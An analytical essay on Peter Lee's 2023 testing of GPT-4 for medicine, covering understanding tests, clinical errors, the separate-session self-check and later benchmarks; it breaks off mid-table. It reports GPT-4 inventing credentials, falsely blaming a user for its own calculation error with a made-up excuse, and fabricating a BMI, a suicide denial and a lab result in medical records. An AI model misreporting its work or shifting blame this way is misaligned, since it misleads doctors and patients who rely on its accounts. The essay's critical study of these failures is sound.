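# Peter Lee of Microsoft Research on GPT-4 in Medicine and Its Risks

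## Peter Lee and the private testing of GPT-4 in 2022

Peter Lee is an American computer scientist who ran Microsoft Research until March 2026. In the autumn of 2022 he had access to an unreleased language model that OpenAI later launched as GPT-4, and he spent months working out what it might do in medicine. In spring 2023 he published his findings in a *New England Journal of Medicine* article with Bubeck and Petro, *Benefits, Limits, and Risks of GPT-4 as an AI Chatbot for Medicine*, and in a book with Carey Goldberg and Isaac Kohane, *The AI Revolution in Medicine*. Goldberg is a medical journalist, and Kohane is a physician who chairs the biomedical informatics department at Harvard Medical School. Lee has no medical training, as he says in the book's first chapter.

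Lee taught at Carnegie Mellon University from 1987 to 2010 and headed its computer science department, according to his Microsoft biography. His best-known research there was on proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a mathematical proof that it is safe to run, so the receiving machine can check the proof without relying on the sender. He then set up a technology office at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, where one of his projects involved millions of people in a search for red weather balloons. Microsoft then hired him to run its laboratory in Redmond, Washington (Microsoft, 2010).

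Accounts disagree about when Lee took over Microsoft Research as a whole. GeekWire reported his appointment as its head in 2020, when he also kept his job running Microsoft Healthcare. A 2026 GeekWire notice gives the date as September 2022, and an encyclopedia entry, *Peter Lee (computer scientist)*, gives 2013. These dates probably refer to different jobs. Edge's *Peter Lee*, an older profile, describes him as a corporate vice president in charge of MSR NExT, a group within Microsoft Research, which may explain the 2013 date. A Microsoft page for an anniversary talk, Lee's *Microsoft Research*, gives him two titles, "Corporate Vice President, Research and Incubations" and "President, Microsoft Research", so the 2022 date may mark a new title or a wider remit, although the book's cover still had the older title in March 2023. In any case, he was head of the research arm while he was testing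 GPT-4. He later became president of Microsoft Science, and Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft's departing science president plans to join Mercedes F1 team*, reported that he was leaving the company.

### The system and the assignment

GPT-4 is a general-purpose language model used through a chat window. The user types a prompt, and the model writes a reply. These exchanges make up a session, and earlier text in the session shapes later answers, so a user can ask "can anyone take it?" and get an answer about a drug mentioned two questions earlier.

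Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) describe how models of this kind learn in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*. The program guesses the next fragment of a text, compares its guess with the actual one, and uses the error to adjust its many internal parameters. Developers then usually train it further for particular kinds of behaviour, often with ratings from people. OpenAI gave GPT-4 no special medical training, but the model learned a great deal of medicine from open internet text, which included medical papers and health websites but no private patient records.

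Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, decided to give a few people early access to learn how the model might affect particular fields. Both companies assigned Lee to find out what the system, then code-named Davinci3, might mean for health care and medical research. He used it daily for more than six months before the public release, over thousands of sessions, and lost sleep over it.

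Lee was an interested party when he tested GPT-4. Microsoft is OpenAI's partner, and Altman wrote the book's foreword. Microsoft had also bought Nuance, which sells medical dictation software, in 2021. Lee says in chapter 2 that it did so partly because clinical paperwork was a business opportunity. He recommends GPT-4 for drafting medical notes, among other uses. The journal article acknowledges that its authors' employment gives them a bias. The journal lists Kohane, Lee's co-author on the book, as a guest editor of the series in which the article ran.

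However, the authors state that neither Harvard Medical School, Microsoft, nor OpenAI "had any editorial control over this book". They also say that they often shortened GPT-4's answers but never altered them, and Lee adds that he mostly printed its first answer to a prompt instead of picking the best of several. This is very useful because readers can check his interpretation against the transcripts, though not against the thousands of sessions he left out.

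### The Davinci3 role-play

Lee's first chapter opens with Davinci3 scolding him. He had given the program an article by Kohane about managing his 90-year-old mother's heart failure with an internet-connected scale and a simple algorithm. Lee was struggling to care for his own elderly father and wondered whether the program could keep his father company in his place. As a trial, he asked Davinci3 to play Kohane in a "conversation" with Kohane's mother.

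Davinci3 replied that the idea was "very risky and ethically questionable". It warned that the mother might discover the deception and feel betrayed, or say something that needed her real son's attention, and offered to help with video calls between the two instead. Lee asked again, "just to humor me", and played the mother. Davinci3 complied under protest. After the scene, it added that "Zak and his mother deserve better than that", which, Lee writes, "stopped me dead in my tracks".

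The exchange made Lee think about how irreplaceable he was in his father's care, and it moved him to spend more time with his father. He also came away thinking that a system like Davinci3 could teach people empathy, though he did not conclude that it had feelings.

There is no reason to doubt that the episode affected Lee, but it is much weaker as evidence about the machine, and he passes over parts of the transcript. Playing the son, Davinci3 offered to come over and do chores, which it could not do. When the "mother" asked for orange juice and mentioned that her doctors didn't want her drinking it, the "son" promised to pick some up. This careless promise to a heart patient came in the same session as a thoughtful warning about deceiving her.

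The scolding also disappeared. When Lee put the request to the finished GPT-4, it answered that it could "certainly take on the role" and reminded him that it was an AI. Lee admits he misses the older version's "flamboyant" behaviour. It is hard to treat the objection as a settled judgment if further development could remove it.

### Does GPT-4 understand?

Chapter 3 is about what Lee calls the Big Question, whether GPT-4 understands what it reads and writes or only combines words by matching patterns. He reports that most leading researchers would answer no, and he names three critics. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethicist, would call the system a "stochastic parrot", meaning a program that strings words together by probability without understanding them. Gary Marcus, a scientist and entrepreneur, thinks this style of machine learning will always fall short unless developers add symbolic reasoning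 and common sense. The linguist Noam Chomsky has called ChatGPT, GPT-4's predecessor, "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching".

Lee tested this by collecting questions from research on the limits of AI systems, typing them into GPT-4 and reading the answers.

On common sense, he began with the paper by Mahowald and colleagues, who separate formal competence (knowing the rules and patterns of a language) from functional competence (using language in the world, which takes reasoning, knowledge and an understanding of other people). They base this distinction on evidence about the brain. The regions that respond to sentences don't respond to arithmetic or logic, and some people who have lost nearly all language can still play chess.

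One of Lee's questions was about a trophy that did not fit into a suitcase: "Is it because it was too small?" GPT-4 said no, since a small trophy would fit easily, and added that the trophy was probably too big or the suitcase too small. Researchers call such puzzles Winograd schemas. Changing one word, "large" to "small", changes what "it" refers to from the trophy to the suitcase. *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation* (2016) explains that a reader needs to know that small things go into large containers and not the reverse. According to *Developments in Sheaf-Theoretic Models of Natural Language Ambiguities* (2024), researchers proposed the puzzles in 2012 as an alternative to Turing's test of machine intelligence, and a model with extra training came close to solving the set in 2019. Hofford put the trophy puzzle online with both answers in *Resolution of Difficult Pronouns Using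 the ROSS Method* (2014), eight years before Lee's tests.

GPT-4 was trained on open internet text up to September 2021, which almost certainly included the puzzle and its solution. Good scores on such puzzles had misled people before. *Back to Square One* (2021) reports that models that had seemed to do well performed no better than chance under stricter scoring. Lee's rewording makes it only slightly less likely that GPT-4 was simply reciting a memorized answer.

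His harder task was "Get your sofa onto the roof of your house." GPT-4 produced a plan with helpers, ropes and a pulley, and many safety warnings. Lee was amazed at its apparent common sense about the physical world. When he asked how to use the pulley, GPT-4 told him to fix it to the roof, run the rope from the sofa through it and pull, and wrongly claimed that this would reduce the force needed. A single fixed pulley only changes the direction of the pull, so the people on the rope still have to match the sofa's full weight. Lee does not mention the mistake. Earlier in the chapter, GPT-4 offers "water" and "fever" as a rhyme in an answer about a poem, and Lee accepts the answer. He says he tried all of Mahowald's examples and dozens of others, but he gives no count or scoring rule, and his marking looks generous.

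Lee next asked GPT-4 moral questions from *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Choi and colleagues, 2021), which describes Delphi, a system built from people's verdicts on thousands of moral situations. The questions included whether a poor person may rob a bank, and whether it is all right to ignore the boss's phone call or stab a cheeseburger. Lee found all of GPT-4's answers reasonable and stressed that it had none of Delphi's specialised training. When he asked whether one may kill one person to save a thousand, GPT-4 declined to answer yes or no, which he took as a hint of "a mind of its own". But OpenAI had used human feedback to tune GPT-4 to turn down certain requests, and "As an AI language model, I cannot" reads like a product of that tuning.

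The best of his tests came from *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023). Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, including when they are wrong. In the standard story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves too. John comes back, and the question is where he thinks the cat is. GPT-3.5, the model before GPT-4, correctly answered that he thinks it is in the basket.

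Ullman then changed small details. In one version, the basket becomes a glass chest and the box is transparent plastic. John can see the cat when he walks into the room, so he should think it is in the box. In another version, the question is about Mark, who moved the cat himself. Ullman read off the probability that GPT-3.5 gave to each possible next word, while Lee asked GPT-4 an open question about what the people think.

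| Story | Right answer | GPT-3.5, tested by Ullman | GPT-4, tested by Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque containers, John's belief | basket | basket, 98% | John goes to the basket first |
| Transparent containers, John's belief | box | chest, 94% | chest, then surprise at seeing the cat in the box |
| Opaque containers, Mark's belief | box | basket, 99% | box |

The middle row is hard to score. GPT-4 wrote that John "would likely think that the cat is still in the glass chest", and then that on entering he would be surprised to see it in the plastic box. By Ullman's standard the first sentence is wrong, because John is already in the room when the question is asked. Read charitably, the answer can be correct, with the first sentence describing John's belief at the door and the second his belief a moment later. GPT-4 also took the transparency into account, which GPT-3.5 had not. The answer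 is therefore half a pass, which improves on GPT-3.5 but falls short of the "consistently" correct record that Lee claims for GPT-4 on these tests. Lee didn't print a follow-up question about where John thinks the cat is *now*, which would have settled the matter.

Later work helps explain the mistake. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed a similar story step by step and found that models often fail because they don't make the everyday inference that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that spelling out such inferences removes many of the errors. It also cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 performed at human level on false-belief tasks, with the caution that the tasks were probably in GPT-4's training data.

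GPT-4's answer about Mark is clearly correct and is probably Lee's best evidence. Ullman's paper appeared in February 2023, long after GPT-4's stated cutoff, so the model is unlikely to have memorised that version.

What do the passes add up to? Lee's stated conclusion is that the tests "fail to prove that GPT-4 lacks understanding". That is mostly right, and it is a modest claim. It doesn't show that GPT-4 has understanding. How far a pass counts in favour depends on how likely a system without understanding would be to pass as well, or in symbols on the ratio

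$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{understanding})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{no understanding})}.$$

The ratio is close to 1 for the trophy puzzle, since a system that had memorised the answer would also pass. It is higher for the question about Mark, though nobody knows by how much. Lee's tests give little reason to accept his further suggestion that GPT-4 may have some kind of understanding that science has not yet identified, though it is possible.

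He also accuses the sceptics of inconsistency: they say that language is separate from thought, yet they keep using language to test for thought. The charge fails because a failed test can expose a gap even if a passed test cannot prove there is none. Ullman makes a version of this point with multiplication. If a machine gets a hundred easy products right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, the failure shows that it never learned the general method, so a score of 99 percent would be misleading. Ullman adds that a pass would not settle the matter, because people judge minds partly by what they know of the process behind the behaviour. A test can therefore be valid for children and still prove little about a language model.

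This is also where the critics are strongest. *Large Language Models* (2023) explains that such arguments contrast mastering the form of language with grasping its meaning. Gebru's and Chomsky's objections concern how the model produces its words, and a transcript contains only the words. Marcus's objection is easier to test, and chapter 3 has some support for it. In a session Kohane ran, GPT-4 got a correlation wrong and then suggested that Kohane had made the mistake. In a 2024 revision of their paper, Mahowald and colleagues note that more and more researchers connect language models to separate tools for calculation and logic, which is roughly the remedy Marcus had in mind.

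The same revision gives less support to outright dismissals of language models. It says the models have already overturned claims that nobody could learn grammar from the statistics of text alone, and it does not hold that reasoning or world knowledge is beyond them. It describes their performance as patchy and warns against relying on single examples, which make up most of what Lee offers.

Lee ends the chapter by asking whether any of this matters for medicine, and suggests that how working with such systems shapes people's minds and actions may matter most. He has a point when the doctor already has a correct answer. But the doctor also needs some idea of when the next answer will be wrong, and a system that has learned a general method will get different questions wrong from one that has learned many examples.

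## What he reported in 2023 about GPT-4's medical skills and errors

Most of Lee's claims about GPT-4's medical skills rest on single transcripts, and only the claim about exams is based on results from many questions. In the journal article, Lee and colleagues print one medical note, one exam question and one informal consultation, all from December 2022, when they were still using a prerelease version. Lee's chapters of the book add examples of paperwork and explanations for patients.

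A transcript can show that GPT-4 is able to do a task, but not how often it succeeds. Someone also has to check that the answer is right. Lee, who is not a doctor, mostly judges answers by how they read.

### Paperwork, consultations and talking to patients

In his book with colleagues, Lee writes that paperwork takes up over 49 percent of the working day of many doctors and nurses. He asked GPT-4 for figures on this, and it gave four, each with a source and a year. Lee added the footnotes himself, and they don't match the text. GPT-4 credited a figure about nurses to the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*, but the footnote cites an article in *Applied Clinical Informatics*. The footnote for a "2020 survey" cites one from 2022. GPT-4 probably made up some of these details, and Lee does not mention the mismatch.

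He then gave GPT-4 the office work for one patient visit. It wrote a summary for the patient, a request for the insurer to approve blood tests, and a record of the tests in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data. The request is clear and usable, but the FHIR record is unusable because it describes a finished result instead of an order. It has the status "final" and a value of 7.2 mmol/L for a test that no laboratory had run. Some fields are obvious placeholders, but software that imported the record could store 7.2 as a real measurement.

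GPT-4 also explained an insurance statement. In its explanation, the insurer allowed $116.62 and paid $102.23, which left the patient owing $24.39. But the difference between the first two amounts is $14.39. An allowed amount of $126.62 would fit the other figures, so GPT-4 probably got a digit wrong.

The consultations have more serious problems. Chapter 2 opens with a woman who has abdominal pain, a fever, a fast pulse and a high lactate level, which can mean her tissues are short of oxygen. GPT-4 suggested appendicitis and mentioned ectopic pregnancy, which usefully led the "doctor" to reconsider a CT scan. When the doctor proposed starting an antibiotic right away, GPT-4 replied that it "may be prudent to wait" if the diagnosis was uncertain, and the doctor agreed. But the woman had warning signs of sepsis, for which doctors normally give antibiotics within about an hour. In the journal's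 example, a patient with chronic lung disease had turned bluish. GPT-4 correctly treated this as urgent and advised keeping oxygen saturation at 90 percent or more, but it gave no upper limit. Doctors usually aim for 88 to 92 percent in such patients, because too much oxygen can harm them.

Lee is better able to judge plain wording, since he is the kind of reader it is meant for. GPT-4 explained a kidney disease to a layperson and then suggested what a doctor might tell the 12-year-old patient, including "It's nothing you did wrong". Lee praises its "startling clarity and compassion". The words are kind and mostly clear, although he reports no ratings from patients or doctors.

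### The exam score

Lee reports that GPT-4 answered more than 90 percent of USMLE questions correctly. He does not say how many questions he used, where they came from or which version of the model answered them. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023), a study from Microsoft and OpenAI, gives these details and reports lower scores on two sets of official practice questions. The pass mark is about 60 percent.

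| How they tested GPT-4 | Self-Assessment (2,173 questions) | Sample Exam (376 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No worked examples in the prompt | 83.76% | 84.31% |
| Five worked examples | 86.65% | 86.70% |
| Five worked examples, text-only questions | 89.51% | 87.77% |

Lee may have used different questions or an earlier version of GPT-4. Nori and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored a few points higher before its safety training, but even then its results on the three parts of the exam suggest an average of about 88 percent. The gap hardly affects the main point that GPT-4 passes easily.

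Memorization probably doesn't explain the result. The practice questions were behind a paywall, and when Nori and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to reproduce them, it never produced a close match. It did reproduce, almost word for word, 17 percent of the questions they tried from a public reading test. They caution that their method can miss memorized text.

It is less clear what a good score means for practice. About one question in seven referred to an image that GPT-4 could not see, and it still got 70 to 80 percent of those right. Well-written exam questions contain a lot of help, because the writer has already picked out the relevant facts and put the right answer on a short list, which nobody does for a doctor with a new patient. Nori and colleagues also did not score GPT-4 on the 13 computer simulations in the last part of the real exam, in which the candidate manages a case as it develops.

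They did test whether GPT-4's confidence reliably indicated its accuracy. When it gave its chosen answer a probability of about 96 percent, it was correct 93 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for GPT-3.5. This is encouraging, but the test covered only multiple-choice questions, and someone reading a chat reply doesn't see the probabilities.

Exam questions have since become too easy to tell the best models apart. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 sets of medical tasks and describes an older collection of mainly question-and-answer tests as mostly saturated. Medical calculations were much harder, and models without a calculator averaged 44 percent on them.

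### The errors Lee described

Lee's best-known example of a hallucination comes from a chat about the diabetes drug metformin. When the user asked Davinci3 how it knew so much, it replied that it had a master's degree in public health, volunteer experience and a family history of diabetes. The user objected, and it replied that it was "just messing around" and had looked the facts up on Google, which was also untrue because it had learned them in training.

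Lee considered such fabrications dangerous because they "almost always look right". He suspected they were linked to the system's ability to imagine what people think and feel, but offered little evidence. In the article, Lee and his colleagues connected the problem with questions that have no single correct answer, and wrote that GPT-4 was almost always right when a simple calculation could give the answer.

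Kohane's test in chapter 3 is a counterexample. He gave GPT-4 ten days of a patient's salt intake and blood pressure. It sensibly warned him that a correlation would not prove salt was the cause, then gave the correlation as 0.88. The correct figure is 0.97. When Kohane told it this, GPT-4 suggested that he might have entered the data wrongly, rounded differently or used another formula, such as Spearman's rank correlation. He can't have got 0.97 from Spearman's formula, which gives exactly 1 here because both series rise every day.

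Kohane then pasted in the output of a statistics program. GPT-4 apologized and explained that it had forgotten to square one of the terms in the sum of squared deviations. Nobody can look up the working, because GPT-4 never showed any, but the excuse can be tested against the formula:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \,\sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The squared deviations are in the denominator. With Kohane's numbers, leaving any one deviation unsquared either makes the denominator smaller, which pushes the result above 0.97, or changes almost nothing, so it can't produce 0.88. The excuse was therefore almost certainly another invention, and Lee suspected so too.

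Lee concludes that GPT-4 "will usually assume that it is right" and the user wrong. One conversation is weak evidence for that, and his chapters include two counterexamples. In one, Davinci3 admitted at once that it had no degree, and in the other it admitted that it had missed a rhyme in a poem. A safer conclusion is that the model's account of its own mistakes is unreliable, whether it is defending itself or apologizing.

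Lee and colleagues also warn that answers depend on the exact wording of a prompt, so users need to develop and test prompts carefully. Lee adds that it is better to tell GPT-4 what to do than what not to do, and that the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. Lee and colleagues expected later systems to be far less sensitive to wording. In 2026, Warner and colleagues still found that changing the order of the answer options affected some models, especially small ones.

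### The separate-session check

Lee's main technical remedy for hallucinations was to have GPT-4 check its own work in a new session. He still wanted a person to review every output. For a medical note, the check works like this:

1. GPT-4 reads the transcript of a visit and drafts a note.
2. The user opens a new session, which contains nothing from the first.
3. The user pastes in the transcript and the draft, and asks for any facts in the note that "don't appear explicitly in the transcript".
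4. The clinician reads the list, supplies missing facts and asks for a corrected note.

Lee's reason for the new session is that GPT-4 "seems to have a hard time 'admitting its own mistakes'" in the old one. Later research supports him. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often fail to correct an error in their own output but do correct the same error when it appears to be someone else's. It measures this blind spot at 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. The models had the knowledge to fix these errors, and they made some of the corrections when prompted to continue with a word like "But" or "However". A new session may help because it presents the draft as someone else's text.

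It is still the same model, though, so if it has learned a wrong dose, it will probably approve that dose in any session. The check should work best on statements that the transcript can confirm or refute.

The metformin chat is a poor demonstration that a new session can catch errors. The new session did identify the invented degree, but the text it received already included the user's objection and Davinci3's admission. It also missed the false claim about Google.

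### The anorexia note

The medical note is a better test. Davinci3 drafted it from a transcript, in a public dataset, of a visit by Meg, a 20-year-old student and runner. The clinician has Meg face away from the scale and never says her weight aloud, but the draft gives her a body-mass index (BMI) of 14.8. Notes about severely underweight patients usually include a BMI, so one would expect a system trained to predict text to supply a likely-looking number.

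The checker flagged the figure but assumed that it was genuine. It wrote that the BMI "is calculated from her weight and height" and advised that the note should say it came from the clinician's measurement or estimate. The clinician then supplied a weight of 87 lb, and the revised note states that 87 lb and 5'5" result in a BMI of 14.8. They don't:

$$\text{BMI} = \frac{703 \times 87}{65^2} \approx 14.5$$

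A BMI of 14.8 would require a weight of about 89 lb, the figure Lee gives in the book. The difference is medically trivial, but GPT-4 had kept the invented number and attached real measurements to it, which made the error harder to notice. Lee and colleagues write that GPT-4 had "corrected the note".

The checker missed other additions altogether.

| Davinci3's draft | Transcript | Checker's response |
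|---|---|---|
| BMI 14.8 | Height only | Flagged it, but as a calculated figure |
| Signs of malnutrition and heart complications | Downy hair, irregular heart rhythms | Asked for the specific signs |
| History of anorexia nervosa and depression | Past treatment and unhappiness, but neither diagnosis | None |
| Patient denies feeling suicidal | The clinician asks, and Meg talks about something else | None |
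| Discussion of hospitalization or intensive outpatient treatment with Meg and her mother | A plan to bring her mother in and discuss "the next step" | None |

Some of these are reasonable inferences, such as anorexia, which the clinician is clearly treating. But the transcript contains no discussion of hospitalization, and the denial of suicidal feelings is a worse error. When asked directly, Meg answers that she is busy and "not concerned about happiness". A doctor who later relied on the note would think the question was settled.

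The revision also introduced an error. The clinician said only that she had ordered a blood count, but GPT-4 added that it was to assess "her anemia", though nobody had diagnosed the patient with anemia. Lee and colleagues do not show a check of the revised note.

The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023 no longer made up the BMI. In chapter 2, Lee prints its note, which lists Meg as "not suicidal", and writes that the note "looks fine, and indeed it is".

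### Later tests of error-finding

Microsoft researchers later measured how well models find mistakes in clinical notes. Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues collected 3,848 texts for *MEDEC* (2024), some based on exam questions and some on real hospital notes. Each text was either correct or contained one planted error, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug. The models had to detect whether a text contained an error and identify the sentence it was in. Two doctors did the same for part of the test set.

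| | Correctly judged whether the text had an error | Found the right sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.7% | 55.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 65.6% |
| o1-preview | 67.5% | 61.4% |
| Doctor 1 | 79.6% | 65.9% |
| Doctor 2 | 71.6% | 66.8% |

About half the texts had errors, so guessing would score around 50 percent in the first column. GPT-4 did better, but not by enough to be reliable. The scores for OpenAI's o1-preview imply that it flagged about 95 percent of the faulty texts, but also about 62 percent of the correct ones. o1-preview did much worse on the hospital notes than on the texts made from public exam questions, which is another reason not to read too much into exam scores.

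MEDEC tests Lee's method only imperfectly, because its checker has no transcript to compare with the note. It has to find errors using medical knowledge, which is probably harder. The models in the table are also at least two years old.

Researchers have since improved both the methods and the tests. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) reports that adding similar worked examples to each prompt helped models find more of the faulty sentences in MEDEC and wrongly change fewer correct ones. *MedErrBench* (2026) argues that the field depends too much on MEDEC, which is in one language and covers few types of error. The new benchmark has 2,506 texts in English, Chinese and Arabic, according to *MedGuards* (2026), which describes a system that divides the checking among several AI agents.

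In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested how much the fresh session itself helps by planting 150 errors in computer code, tutorials and presentation scripts and having Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. A review in a fresh session found 27 percent of the errors, and a single review in the original session found 28 percent. The fresh session raised fewer false alarms, but its overall score was not significantly better. It did clearly better than a second review in the original session. This is weak support for Lee's advice, and the study has problems: it has a single author, who discarded one set of results after failing to verify where they came from. Song's fresh reviewer also saw only the finished text, while Lee's had the transcript as well.

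A different model may be better for the second review. Song (2026) found in a follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, that one fresh-session review plus one review by another company's model caught 57 percent of the planted errors, compared with 43 percent for two fresh-session reviews by the original model. Two reviews by the other company's best model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come more from that model's ability than from using two different models.

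A useful checker has to catch errors without rejecting too much correct work. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), models reviewing their own answers caught more errors than any other reviewer, but they also rejected 35 percent of the answers that were already right, and accuracy did not improve significantly. They made 6.6 rejections for every useful repair, while a reviewer from a different model family made 2.3. In a clinic, each rejection would send a doctor back to the transcript, and a busy doctor may soon stop checking them.

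## His advice on safe use and the first replies, 2023 to 2024

Lee and his colleagues make three points in the prologue to their book that they hope readers will accept. The first is that GPT-4 could greatly improve medicine. The second is that, because it is also risky, testing "on the widest possible scale" should begin at once and the public should learn its limits. The third is that work should also begin right away on giving as many people as possible access to it. The last two aims are in tension because a widely used product is hard to withdraw if the tests go badly, but Lee and his colleagues did not expect doctors or patients to wait for results.

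Before making these points, the prologue tells a story about a hospital doctor who consults GPT-4 throughout her shift. The hospital's administrators do not condone this, and she and her colleagues double-check its answers before acting on them. Her checking relies largely on GPT-4 itself. When it suggests a drug for a patient in crisis, she asks it for the study behind the suggestion and has it summarize the study, though she also looks at the patient's blood count.

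The story also contains a mistake. Another patient has myeloma, a blood cancer, but GPT-4 reports trial results from people with melanoma, usually a skin cancer. Neither the doctor nor the nurse reacts. This is almost certainly the authors' slip and not a planned hallucination, but it shows how an error can get past several readers because the sentence sounds right.

### Human review and the AI verifier

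Lee writes in chapter 2 that people will always have to review GPT-4's output. He also expects an "AI verifier" to join the doctor, patient and AI assistant. It would extend the separate-session check to everyone's work, including the doctor's, since a doctor who writes a note by hand can also miscalculate a BMI or leave it out.

Lee has the doctor and the AI review each other's work, but he does not say what happens when they disagree. He wants to keep GPT-4 "subordinate to the judgment, experience, and empathy of human doctors", which suggests that the doctor decides. But in chapter 3 he tells users to be especially alert when GPT-4 flags their work as mistaken. Because the verifier is meant to point out mistakes, a doctor who takes this advice too far will ignore it even when it is right.

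At a conference for health workers later in 2023, Lee told doctors and nurses to "do your own work" and then use AI as a "second set of eyes", according to Fierce Healthcare's *'It can be life or death'* (2023). This reverses the order in his note-writing example, where GPT-4 writes first and the doctor checks. Doctors who have already reached a diagnosis can compare it with the AI's, while those who start from a finished draft have to find the faults in a text that reads well. However, doing the work first saves no time, and saving time is the main reason to automate paperwork, so Lee probably meant the advice for clinical decisions. The same report says hospitals had mostly started with administrative uses because of the risk of hallucinations.

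Reviewing GPT-4's output also takes time. In the journal article, Lee and colleagues ask how much more fact-checking than proofreading it needs, but do not answer. In a March 2023 lecture, which GeekWire covered, Lee gave the example of GPT-4 rounding a figure in a doctor's note down instead of up. A reviewer would have to redo the calculation to notice the error.

### Why GPT-4 was hard to validate

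Clinical validation means evidence that a tool is safe and useful for a stated clinical task, and GPT-4 has no stated task. The journal article describes earlier medical AI as having a "precisely defined operating envelope". For example, if a program looks for one disease in chest X-rays, testers can run it on X-rays for which they know the answer, count the missed cases and false alarms, and approve it for that use alone. GPT-4 will answer a question about a drug dose, draft a letter to an insurer and reassure a worried parent, and a good result on one of these tasks is little evidence of how well it does the others.

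The model also kept changing. Lee and colleagues warned that its performance might get worse as well as better over time, so a hospital could test one version and end up using another.

Lee did not claim to have a solution and left the first attempt at one to Kohane. Chapter 4, which Kohane wrote, discusses ways to assess GPT-4's reliability. Kohane also said, at a Harvard event for the book in spring 2023 that the Countway Library transcribed, that he did not know which medical sources GPT-4 had learned from. He said this could matter because doctors in Southeast Asia may practise differently from doctors in Boston.

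One way to address the problem is to validate each use separately. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) sorts medical uses of AI into five categories based on real clinical work, including treatment decisions, note-writing and communication with patients. Separate validation gives a general-purpose model something like the defined range of use that Lee found missing, but users can still enter requests that nobody has tested.

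### Regulation and patients' own use

In 2023 Lee mostly asked questions about regulation. In chapter 1 he asks whether GPT-4 needs a licence or certificate and whether governments should regulate it, but takes no side. At Harvard he said the medical community should "take ownership of the question of whether, when and how" to use such technology. Goldberg went further than Lee. She wanted international bodies to act "yesterday" and liked Altman's suggestion of an agency like the one that oversees nuclear power.

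When an audience member asked about warnings that AI could end the world, Lee said GPT-4 would "absolutely not" cause human extinction. He was less sure about the long run and asked whether the world would be safe if everyone had "ultimate technological power". He favoured approaching that point gradually, with careful thought at every step. This was already OpenAI's strategy for releasing its products, and it suited Microsoft commercially.

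Lee called fair access "perhaps the biggest question of all". At Harvard, Kohane linked it to differences among doctors more than to poverty. Even in the hospitals affiliated with Harvard Medical School, he said, some doctors are brilliant and others are not, or are too harried to do good work. He hoped AI would bring the rest up to the level of the best. He recalled that during his training, doctors met after clinics to go over about 30 patients together and changed the treatment of four or five. Doctors no longer have time for these meetings, and he expected AI to fill the role their colleagues had played.

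Patients were already using chatbots on their own. Goldberg told the audience about a nurse with severe hand pain whose doctor had sent her to two specialists. The nurse typed her clinical details into a chatbot, which listed drugs that could cause such pain. She was taking one of them, and the pain went away when she stopped. Goldberg had heard the story second-hand, and people seldom pass on stories in which a chatbot's list didn't help. Stopping a prescribed drug without advice can be dangerous.

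Lee's main safeguard, review by a clinician, doesn't protect patients who use a chatbot alone at home. According to GeekWire, an editorial published with the journal article warned that people without medical training may be more easily fooled. Lee and colleagues predicted that patients would use chatbots more and more, but the book's first three chapters offer patients on their own little beyond general advice to check the output and ask a doctor.

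### The first replies

David Shaywitz, a physician-scientist who moderated the Harvard event, reviewed the book very favourably. He said it did not read like "corporate claptrap" and praised it for pointing out the harm medicine does by leaving a powerful tool unused. He was not a neutral reviewer, since he lectures in Kohane's department and had worked with Lee on an earlier project.

He was more critical in his questions to Lee than in his verdict. If doctors use GPT-4 to write requests for insurance approval, he said, insurers can use it to write the refusals, and the dispute will be between two programs. Lee admitted that this was a "real valid point". He repeated Bill Gates's remark about a sender who uses GPT-4 to expand three bullet points into an email and a recipient who uses it to shrink the email back to three. Lee hoped that AI would eventually connect doctors, insurers and researchers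 directly, but said that this was now a "societal and business issue".

Shaywitz also recalled that the technology in their earlier project had been good enough, and that the obstacle was data stuck in separate systems. Lee replied that GPT-4 seemed to be a "universal translator" for health information. The FHIR record in Lee's book contains an invented test result, which gives reason to doubt that description.

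On June 22, 2023, the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed two letters about the article, one by Kataoka and So, who work in Japan, and one by Fernandes and Souto, from Brazil. The same month ACEP Now (2023), a magazine for emergency doctors, discussed the metformin chat. It called GPT-4's first answer accurate but unsurprising, given how much text about the drug exists, and took the invented degree as a sign that such models do not rely on "underlying reasoning and insight". That conclusion is too strong, since people who reason well also make things up, but the example does show that a fluent answer is poor evidence of reasoning.

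### The Stanford questions

Lee and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 "generally provides useful responses" to the informal questions that doctors ask each other, and they gave one example. Researchers at Stanford published figures a day after the article appeared.

They used questions that doctors had sent between 2017 and 2019 to a Stanford consultation service, which answered them by analysing the records of similar patients. One question was whether patients on ibuprofen reach a different peak blood sugar from patients on acetaminophen. Twelve doctors compared GPT-4's answers with the service's reports. For each GPT-4 answer, they said whether any part was wrong enough to harm a patient and whether the answer would lead them to the same action as the report.

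The researchers counted the results in two ways. Stanford HAI's *How Well Do Large Language Models Support Clinician Information Needs?* (2023) covers 64 questions and counts every doctor's judgment separately. The full paper, by Dash, Thapa and colleagues (2023), covers 66 questions and records a verdict only when at least seven of the twelve doctors agreed on it.

| Verdict on GPT-4's answer | Share of all judgments (64 questions) | Answers with a majority for this verdict (66 questions) |
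|---|---|---|
| Could harm a patient | 7% | 0 |
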